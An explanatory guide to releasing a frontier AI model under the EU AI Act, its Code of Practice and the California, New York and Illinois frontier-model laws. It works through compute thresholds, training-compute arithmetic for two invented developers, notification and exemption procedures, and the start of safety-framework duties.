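# Releasing a frontier AI model under regulation: classification, evaluation, risk reports and dealings with regulators

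## How releasing a model became a regulated process

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. Until 2023, developers of frontier models decided for themselves what to test before release and what to tell the public. Since August 2025 in the EU and January 2026 in California, developers of the largest models have had to provide a set of documents to the authorities and the public. Requirements in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

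A model usually reaches people in stages. The developer's own staff use it first, to write code or run research. The developer may then give limited access to a few chosen customers or outside testers, who work with the model under contract. Public access follows, through an app or a paid interface that other companies' software can call. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can still change it or switch it off. Some developers also publish the weights, the numerical parameters set in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it and retrain it, and the developer cannot take it back.

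The legal duties apply at different stages. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets somebody outside the company use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving the model to an outside tester mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Internal use does not count either, but the largest developers must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months.

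### From model cards to statutes

At first, developers chose what to publish about their models. In 2018 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document describing what a model is for, how well it performs and which groups of people it performs worse for. OpenAI and other developers later wrote system cards, which are longer and describe how the developer tested a model, what it found and which safeguards it added. Nobody outside the company could require it to run a particular test or publish a bad result.

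In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models internally and externally before release and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use its compute threshold, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes for Illinois. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are standing documents that set out which risks a developer tracks, what levels of risk it accepts and what it does when a model reaches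 one of those levels.

State legislators at first wanted more than disclosure. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to liability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) partly attributes the focus on transparency in the next year's bills to the fight over SB 1047. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 still barred developers from some risky releases, but the amended act does not.

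Most of the remaining requirements made existing practice compulsory. The New York legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frameworks, but that "not all developers" gave consistent and sufficient information. Under the act, a developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by putting the required facts in a system card or model card. A firm that already wrote thorough system cards barely has to change their format, but it now breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so in good faith and with reasonable grounds. A large developer can also face a penalty for departing from its own framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws.

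### The laws and the Code of Practice

One chapter of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing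 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one accepted way to meet those duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers, while its third, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. In a statement published with that chapter, the experts who led its drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it.

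Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission and the member states have confirmed as adequate for that purpose. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must work out and defend its own way of meeting them. Signatories, in turn, accept specific requirements on points the Act leaves open. For example, they give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*).

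By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission's August 2026 list of more than 180 signatories is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

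California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. It covers developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, but imposes its fullest duties only on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York and Illinois use the same revenue threshold (KPMG, 2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as relying on disclosure rather than restrictions on what models may do.

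New York's RAISE Act applies to the same group of developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments replaced all of the act's operative text and moved the effective date from ninety days after enactment to 1 January 2027. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act.

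Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Like the earlier laws, it applies to frontier developers, and its requirements start in stages. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and large frontier developers must have a disclosure statement on file from that day. They do not have to publish a framework or undergo an annual independent audit until 1 January 2028. The enacted text sets no later date for the transparency report, so that report is due a year before the framework whose risk assessments it has to summarise. This gap will matter little to a developer that already has a framework for California.

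In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey finds that all three state laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of industry pressure, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

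### The sequence of steps

The table follows a model through the process. The EU column applies to a signatory of the Code whose model carries systemic risk, and the state column applies to a large frontier developer.

| Step | EU: document and recipient | California, New York, Illinois: document and recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Estimate of training compute; the provider keeps it as the basis for notification | Record of training compute and group revenue; the developer keeps it |
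| Notify | Notification of a model with systemic risk, to the Commission | Disclosure statement, to the state agency in New York and Illinois; none in California |
| Adopt a framework | Safety and Security Framework, to the AI Office | Frontier AI framework, to the public on the developer's website (Illinois from 2028) |
| Evaluate | Test results, to the AI Office within the Model Report | Risk assessments, to the public in summary; summaries on internal use, to the state agency |
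| Report | Model Report, to the AI Office; technical documentation, to the AI Office on request and to firms building on the model; training-content summary, to the public | Transparency report, to the public on the developer's website |
| Answer questions | Reply to a request for information, to the AI Office | Reply to inquiries through a named contact, to the state agency in New York and Illinois |
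| Report incidents and changes | Serious-incident report and updated Model Report, to the AI Office | Critical safety incident report, to the state agency and in Illinois also the Attorney General; new transparency report after a substantial modification, to the public |

The Code's Model Report describes one model's risks and safeguards. The three state agencies are California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. From 2028, an Illinois developer also publishes its auditor's report, with redactions, and sends a copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

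The two columns differ most in who can read the results. In the EU, developers send the regulator a detailed account of a model's risks. The states rely mainly on publication and reserve confidential filings for incidents and developers' internal use of their models. A developer under both regimes therefore writes up the same tests twice, once in full for the AI Office and once for the public, without the details it wants to keep from competitors.

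### Filing and approval

Every step in the table is a filing. A developer does not need approval from the AI Office or any of the three states before releasing a model, though the AI Office can intervene later. Under the Code, a signatory identifies and analyses the systemic risks, then uses criteria it set in its own framework to decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.

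The disclosure statement in New York and Illinois comes closest to a licence. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the agency's costs. The statement must list names, addresses, major owners and three contact people, but it doesn't have to describe what the model can do. Neither act provides for the agency to refuse a statement because it considers a model unsafe. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

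A developer needs a regulator's agreement only when it seeks relief from a duty. A large developer needs the office's agreement to send New York its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months. A provider whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides.

Federal policy in the United States is also voluntary on paper. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the Commerce Department since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework through which developers can give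 the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. That section of the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials briefed companies on the framework in August. It covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it does not clearly define which of them count as state-of-the-art. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework in September.

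In practice, releases have gone less smoothly than the order suggests. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two interventions in June 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, and officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the outlet that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk. If she is right, a developer can complete every filing in the table and still need the government's consent, for which there are no published criteria.

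Congress may put such a power into law. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If enacted, the bill could make much of the table's state column obsolete.

### Two invented developers

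Two invented firms serve as examples for each step. The small developer has 120 staff and €40 million in yearly revenue. It has trained a model with 120 billion active parameters (the part of the network used for any one piece of text) on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The large developer has €10 billion in yearly revenue and has trained a model using 2×10^27 operations. Both offer their models to customers in the EU and in all three states.

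The large developer has to take every step in both columns. The small developer has no obligations in the three states for this model, because training it took too little compute. In the EU, its model is very near the threshold for systemic risk. If the model is below the threshold, the firm only needs the documentation, copyright policy and training summary required of every provider. If it is above, the firm, which has 120 people, must also notify the Commission and carry out the same kinds of risk assessment as a company with 250 times its revenue.

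## Deciding whether a model and its developer are covered

A developer can mostly work out whether it and its model are covered with arithmetic, before training starts. In the EU, it checks whether the model is general-purpose, whether the firm counts as the model's provider, and whether the model carries systemic risk. These tests don't depend on company size. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer checks how much compute it used and then how much revenue it had.

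The document to work from in the EU is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading, so a firm that departs from that reading should expect to defend its choice.

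### General-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do and sets no numerical threshold. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text (including code), speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The Commission checked the threshold against eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which had taken 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 FLOP to train. Its working paper for the public consultation had suggested 10^22, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that some of its original reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

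The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication, and there are exceptions on both sides of it. A speech transcription model may produce text and take 10^24 FLOP to train, but it falls outside the definition because it does one narrow job. A chess engine or weather model of the same size also falls outside. A model below 10^23 FLOP falls inside if it is unusually versatile. The exceptions matter mostly to makers of specialised models, who should write down why theirs is narrow. The small developer can't make that argument for its language model, which is about a hundred times over the threshold.

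### Providers and the EU market

A firm can be a provider wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A first release in the EU counts whether it is through a paid interface, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or a phone app. A firm that uploads its model to somebody else's repository is still the provider. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

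A developer that sells only to customers outside the EU may still be covered by EU rules. If a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission regards the original developer as the model's provider. The developer can prevent this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way" from where others may distribute or use the model. The customer then becomes the provider.

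### Models that stay inside the company

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that only the developer's own staff use. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a developer that keeps a model in-house does not supply it to anyone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

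The European Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market when the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. This matches recital 97 of the Act, which exempts other purely internal processes. Recitals, which form a law's explanatory preamble, can guide the reading of its articles but cannot create duties by themselves, so a developer would have grounds to challenge the Commission's view in court.

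Coverage is hardest to decide when a developer uses a model for AI research. Suppose the large developer trains a model that it never sells, and uses it to write training code and generate data for the models it does sell. The firm could call this research and development, but the Commission could reply that the firm's products now depend on the model. On the Commission's reading, a model that answers customers' emails or approves their refunds looks covered, and one that researchers only experiment with does not. Much of what a leading laboratory does with an unreleased model falls between these two cases.

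The dispute matters less if the firm plans to release the model eventually. The Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle. It counts the lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, which is the main run on general data that gives the model its basic abilities.

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a firm can become a frontier developer without releasing anything. The transparency report is due only on deployment, but a large frontier developer's framework must also address catastrophic risk from internal use.

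### Estimating training compute

The remaining tests depend on training compute. The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate it, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and expects them to record their assumptions. Providers can base the estimate on the model's architecture or on the hardware.

The architecture method counts the operations that the network performs on its training data. For a standard language model the approximation is

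C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two passes that the network makes over each token. A forward pass produces a prediction and takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about four.

The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and defines P as the total number of parameters. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, P should be the number of parameters active on each token, because the Commission's more general rule multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, and inactive parameters add no operations.

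Whether the formula uses active or total parameters can decide whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any given token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP with active parameters, well below the threshold, and 6×10^25 FLOP with total parameters, well above it.

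For the small developer, with 120 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × 1.2×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 1.08×10^25 FLOP.

This training compute is 8% above the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and about a tenth of California's. Training on 13.8 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would have kept the model just under the EU threshold.

The hardware method starts from the chips:

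C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the firm applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. Suppose the small developer used 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 77 days. The Commission puts that chip's peak at 989 trillion operations per second. The total is again 1.08×10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, but at 35% it falls to 9.4×10^24, which is below the threshold.

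Utilisation is often the least certain of the four numbers, and monitoring software can overstate it by including operations that the chips repeat only to save memory. The Commission does not count these repeated operations. A firm this close to the threshold would do better to estimate compute from the model's architecture and use its hardware logs as a check. Operations at lower numerical precision count the same as any others.

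The 10^25 threshold applies to the provider's estimate, despite the 30% margin. The true figure for the small developer could lie anywhere from 7.6×10^24 to 1.4×10^25. A provider must notify the Commission if its estimate exceeds the threshold, and must keep monitoring its compute if the estimate falls short.

### What counts besides the main training run

For the 10^23 test, a developer counts only the compute that directly updated the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, it counts cumulative compute, which the European Commission defines as all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and the training behind any existing weights that the developer started from or merged into the model.

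Synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one, can add a good deal to the compute total. Unless the data is publicly accessible, the developer must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for material it discarded. Suppose the small developer used a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens, kept the best trillion and published none of it. Generation needs only forward passes, so the extra compute is 2 × 1.2×10^11 × 10^13 = 2.4×10^24 FLOP. This raises the total to 1.3×10^25, and nine tenths of the increase comes from discarded text. By the same logic, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and is scored, should count as well. A firm that wants a defensible number needs to log this work as it happens, because it will struggle to reconstruct it a year later.

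The Commission leaves out compute that did not feed into the model directly:

- testing and red-teaming, in which staff or outsiders attack the model to find its weaknesses
- exploratory experiments whose only product was a lesson for the researchers
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distilled this one, that is, whose outputs it used to teach the smaller model

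Training after release also counts toward a model's compute total, because the Commission regards everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. If the small developer had stopped at 13 trillion tokens, its model would be at 9.4×10^24 FLOP, and a few rounds of reinforcement learning could push it over the threshold months after customers had started using it.

### The presumption of systemic risk, and designation

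Under the Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception.

The presumption is fixed, but the European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as models improve. The small developer trained its model with about half a percent of the compute that the large developer used, so it can plausibly argue that its model is far behind the most advanced models. Until the Commission accepts that argument, the small developer has all the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk.

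The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It must conclude that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute or its cost
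- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and its number of registered end users

A model that was cheap to train could therefore qualify if it has many business customers. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only if it has new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold without the provider notifying it. The duties then date back to the day the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider.

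A model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, would still meet the Act's definition of systemic risk if it matched the best models in the world. But developers must notify the Commission only if a model reaches the threshold or if they make a large enough modification to a model with high-impact capabilities, so the Commission would have to learn about this model some other way.

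### The state tests

The state laws have a simpler test. SB 53 covers foundation models, which it defines much as the EU defines general-purpose models, if their training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York and Illinois use the same figure. A developer that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large one if its revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million. A start-up that raised enough money to train such a model but had little revenue would be a frontier developer with the lighter set of duties.

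California's compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Unlike the EU's definition, California's does not mention generating synthetic data. A developer close to 10^26 operations may therefore need to calculate two totals for one model.

| Test | Threshold | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
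| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, images or video | Yes | Yes |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, by 8% | Yes, 200 times over |
| California, New York, Illinois: frontier model | 10^26 operations | No | Yes, 20 times over |
| California, New York, Illinois: large frontier developer | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | No | Yes |

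### Modifying another firm's model

Most companies that work with AI models adapt one that somebody else trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider. The European Commission considers it one if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifications above this threshold as exceptional.

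If a firm trains the small developer's model further with 4×10^24 FLOP, it becomes the provider of the modified model, because it has used more than a third of the original's 1.08×10^25 FLOP (3.6×10^24). The original carries systemic risk, so the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The firm must therefore notify the Commission and take on the risk assessment, even though it used less than half of 10^25 FLOP itself. Had it used only 3×10^24 FLOP, it would have remained a customer. If the original model does not carry systemic risk, the new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification.

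A firm often cannot find out how much compute went into the original model. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3×10^24 FLOP when the original carries systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 when it doesn't. This makes the limit oddly low for the biggest models. A third of the large developer's 2×10^27 FLOP is 6.7×10^26, but if the developer keeps its compute secret, a firm that builds on its model and can't estimate the figure faces a limit 200 times lower.

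The rule also misses dangerous changes that take far less than a third of the original compute, such as training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The Commission's underlying principle is broader. It covers any significant change in the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", and the one-third figure is only an indication of such a change. The Commission could apply this principle to someone who removes a model's refusals, but nobody could tell in advance which changes it would consider significant.

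In California, a firm counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so it does not become one merely by fine-tuning another company's frontier model.

### The open-source exemption

A provider that publishes a model's weights under an open licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the EU requires for the authorities and for firms that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because outsiders can learn little about the data from the weights. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk, so the small developer gains nothing from it. If the firm had trained on 13 trillion tokens, an open release would have left it with only the policy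 and the summary.

The conditions are stricter than the word "open" usually suggests. The provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the European Commission, a licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users. Meta's licences for its Llama models have contained such a user limit. A licence may include proportionate safety terms that restrict use in particularly risky areas.

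The provider must not make money from access either. It loses the exemption if it charges commercial users but not academics, or if the model is available only on the provider's own website and that site charges or shows advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless the provider needs the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially from it. SB 53 has no comparable exemption for open models.

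### What compute misses

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the thresholds for measuring only one dimension and sees them as a departure from the Act's original technology-neutral approach. Efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine such thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025).

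Gains in training efficiency are the most lasting problem with a fixed compute threshold. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so increasingly capable models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 rivalled leading closed models of its day on many benchmarks with about a third of the compute that triggers the EU presumption. Meanwhile, chips are getting faster and cheaper, so firms like the small developer cross the threshold with models that are well behind the best.

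Distillation makes the compute figure even less informative. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. If those outputs are not public, the developer must count the compute used to generate them, but not the far greater compute used to train the larger model. The small model gains some of the larger model's capabilities, but its recorded compute is a small fraction of the larger model's.

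Training compute also doesn't reflect how a customer runs the model. A system that works on a problem for hours, or runs as a hundred parallel copies, can succeed at tasks it fails in a single quick attempt. A developer could make its model much more capable in practice after release without increasing its training compute.

Legislators keep training compute as the measure mainly because a developer knows it in advance. A firm has to reserve chips and budget for a training run months ahead, so it can tell before it starts whether the law will apply. Capability tests can be run only once a model exists, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. Compute is also easy to calculate, and it combines the size of the model and the quantity of data in one figure. The European Commission says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller firms could apply as easily, and may take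 benchmarks into account.

These are good reasons for using compute to decide whom a regulator should look at first, but weaker reasons for using it to decide who carries the full set of duties. The EU can correct mistakes by designating a dangerous model below the compute threshold or exempting a harmless one above it, though both take staff and expertise. SB 53 gives no agency the power to designate a model, so it does not cover a distilled or unusually efficient model below 10^26 operations.

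Verification is a further weakness. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter from The Future Society and other groups, which pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the ones on compute. A firm at 1.08×10^25 FLOP has an obvious incentive to find an assumption that lowers its estimate to 9.9×10^24, and a regulator with access only to that estimate would have trouble proving it wrong.

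### The review of the 10^25 threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must update the thresholds when necessary, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. It does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it can adopt without putting the Act back through the full legislative process.

Governments began pressing for a change to the threshold before the duties had started. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that France asked the Commission in January 2025 to update it by that August. By July, Germany had joined France in wanting a higher threshold, to spare local firms. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, supported a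 revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September.

The Commission had not set a new compute threshold by the end of August 2025. In February 2026 an internal Commission note made the threshold review one of the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is unfortunate, because the Commission would need better criteria to rely less on compute. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Commission's website has since described the threshold as "currently under review". The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth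 meeting*, about a meeting of member states' representatives on 18 November 2026, does not include the threshold in its list of topics.

A developer planning a model now should work with the current threshold of 10^25. Even after the Commission adopts a delegated act raising the threshold, the European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object before it can take effect. Almost any increase, such as one to 2×10^25, would take the small developer's model out of the presumption, and only designation could then bring it back in. The presumption would still apply to the large developer's model unless the Commission raised the threshold more than two-hundredfold.

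From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 training operations, but only the legislature can change them.

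## Notifying the authorities and adopting a safety framework

A provider that expects its model to pass 10^25 FLOP must tell the European Commission well before release, and often before training starts. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it then has at most four weeks to adopt a safety framework. The framework takes far more work than the notice, which is a short document about compute, because the provider has to commit in advance to conditions under which it would hold a model back.

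### The notice

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the text of the AI Act as amended to July 2026, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission. The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main training run begins, so in practice the two weeks start with that estimate if it is above the threshold.

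Suppose the small developer's management approves its training plan on Monday, 1 March 2027. The plan's estimated compute is 1.08×10^25 FLOP, so the notice is due by 15 March, even if training has not started. If management had approved a run on 13.5 trillion tokens, the estimate would have been 9.7×10^24 FLOP and the firm would only have had to monitor its compute. If it had then decided in May to add another trillion tokens, the notice period would have started in May.

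The notice must give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, here 1.1×10^25, and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The provider submits the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform that also takes frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A firm that notifies the Commission before training discloses a product it hasn't announced, so it should mark what it considers confidential in the notice.

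### Arguing that the model poses no systemic risk

When it notifies the European Commission, a provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the Commission will ask whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, the model's benchmark scores, and any other factors relevant to its capability.

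If the model doesn't exist yet, the provider can submit forecasts. These usually come from scaling analyses, which predict a large model's scores from those of smaller models trained in the same way. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the training data and methods, the tools the model will use and how much text it can handle.

The small developer can compare its forecast scores with the published scores of the leading models. This comparison is weaker because the developer made the forecasts itself, so it should also show how accurate its forecasts for earlier models were.

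A provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. This argument seems unlikely to succeed. The Commission does not accept planned or existing safeguards as a reason, because a model that needs them still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. Safeguards count only later, as part of the risk mitigation that the Act requires.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, hears its response and gives it access to the file. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. In the opening statement of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for these disputes. Without one, the small developer has to write its framework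 while it waits, and if the Commission takes six months to accept its arguments, it will have done much of the work it was trying to avoid.

If the Commission accepts, the provider is free of the extra duties from the day it learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave was incomplete or wrong. The small developer, for example, would have to notify again if later reinforcement learning pushed its model's scores far above the forecasts. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also still designate the model under the Annex XIII criteria.

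A provider whose model the Commission has designated on those criteria can later ask for a reassessment, but Article 52 gives a rejected provider no such right. The rejected provider can only bring an action before the EU's General Court, normally within two months. This gap is odd, because a model near the frontier in 2027 may be far behind it by 2029.

### The authorised representative

A provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places its model on the market. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the representative verifies the provider's compliance, holds copies of its documentation and deals with the AI Office and national authorities. Under Article 54 of the Act, the representative must keep the technical documentation available for ten years after release. It must also end the mandate, and tell the AI Office why, if it has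 reason to think the provider is breaching its duties. A careful representative will therefore want evidence of compliance before taking on a client.

The notice can fall due months before the provider has to appoint a representative, because the notice depends on training and the appointment depends on release. In that case the provider files the notice itself. A non-EU firm with newer models already on the EU market cannot put off the appointment in this way. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the August 2026 requests showed the AI Office expected providers to have appointed a representative by then. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so it has seen the AI Office's approach at first hand but also profits from the advice.

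### What the framework is for, and when it is due

The Code introduces the safety framework, which the AI Act does not mention, as a way of meeting the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider that hasn't signed the Code must report to the AI Office how else it intends to comply.

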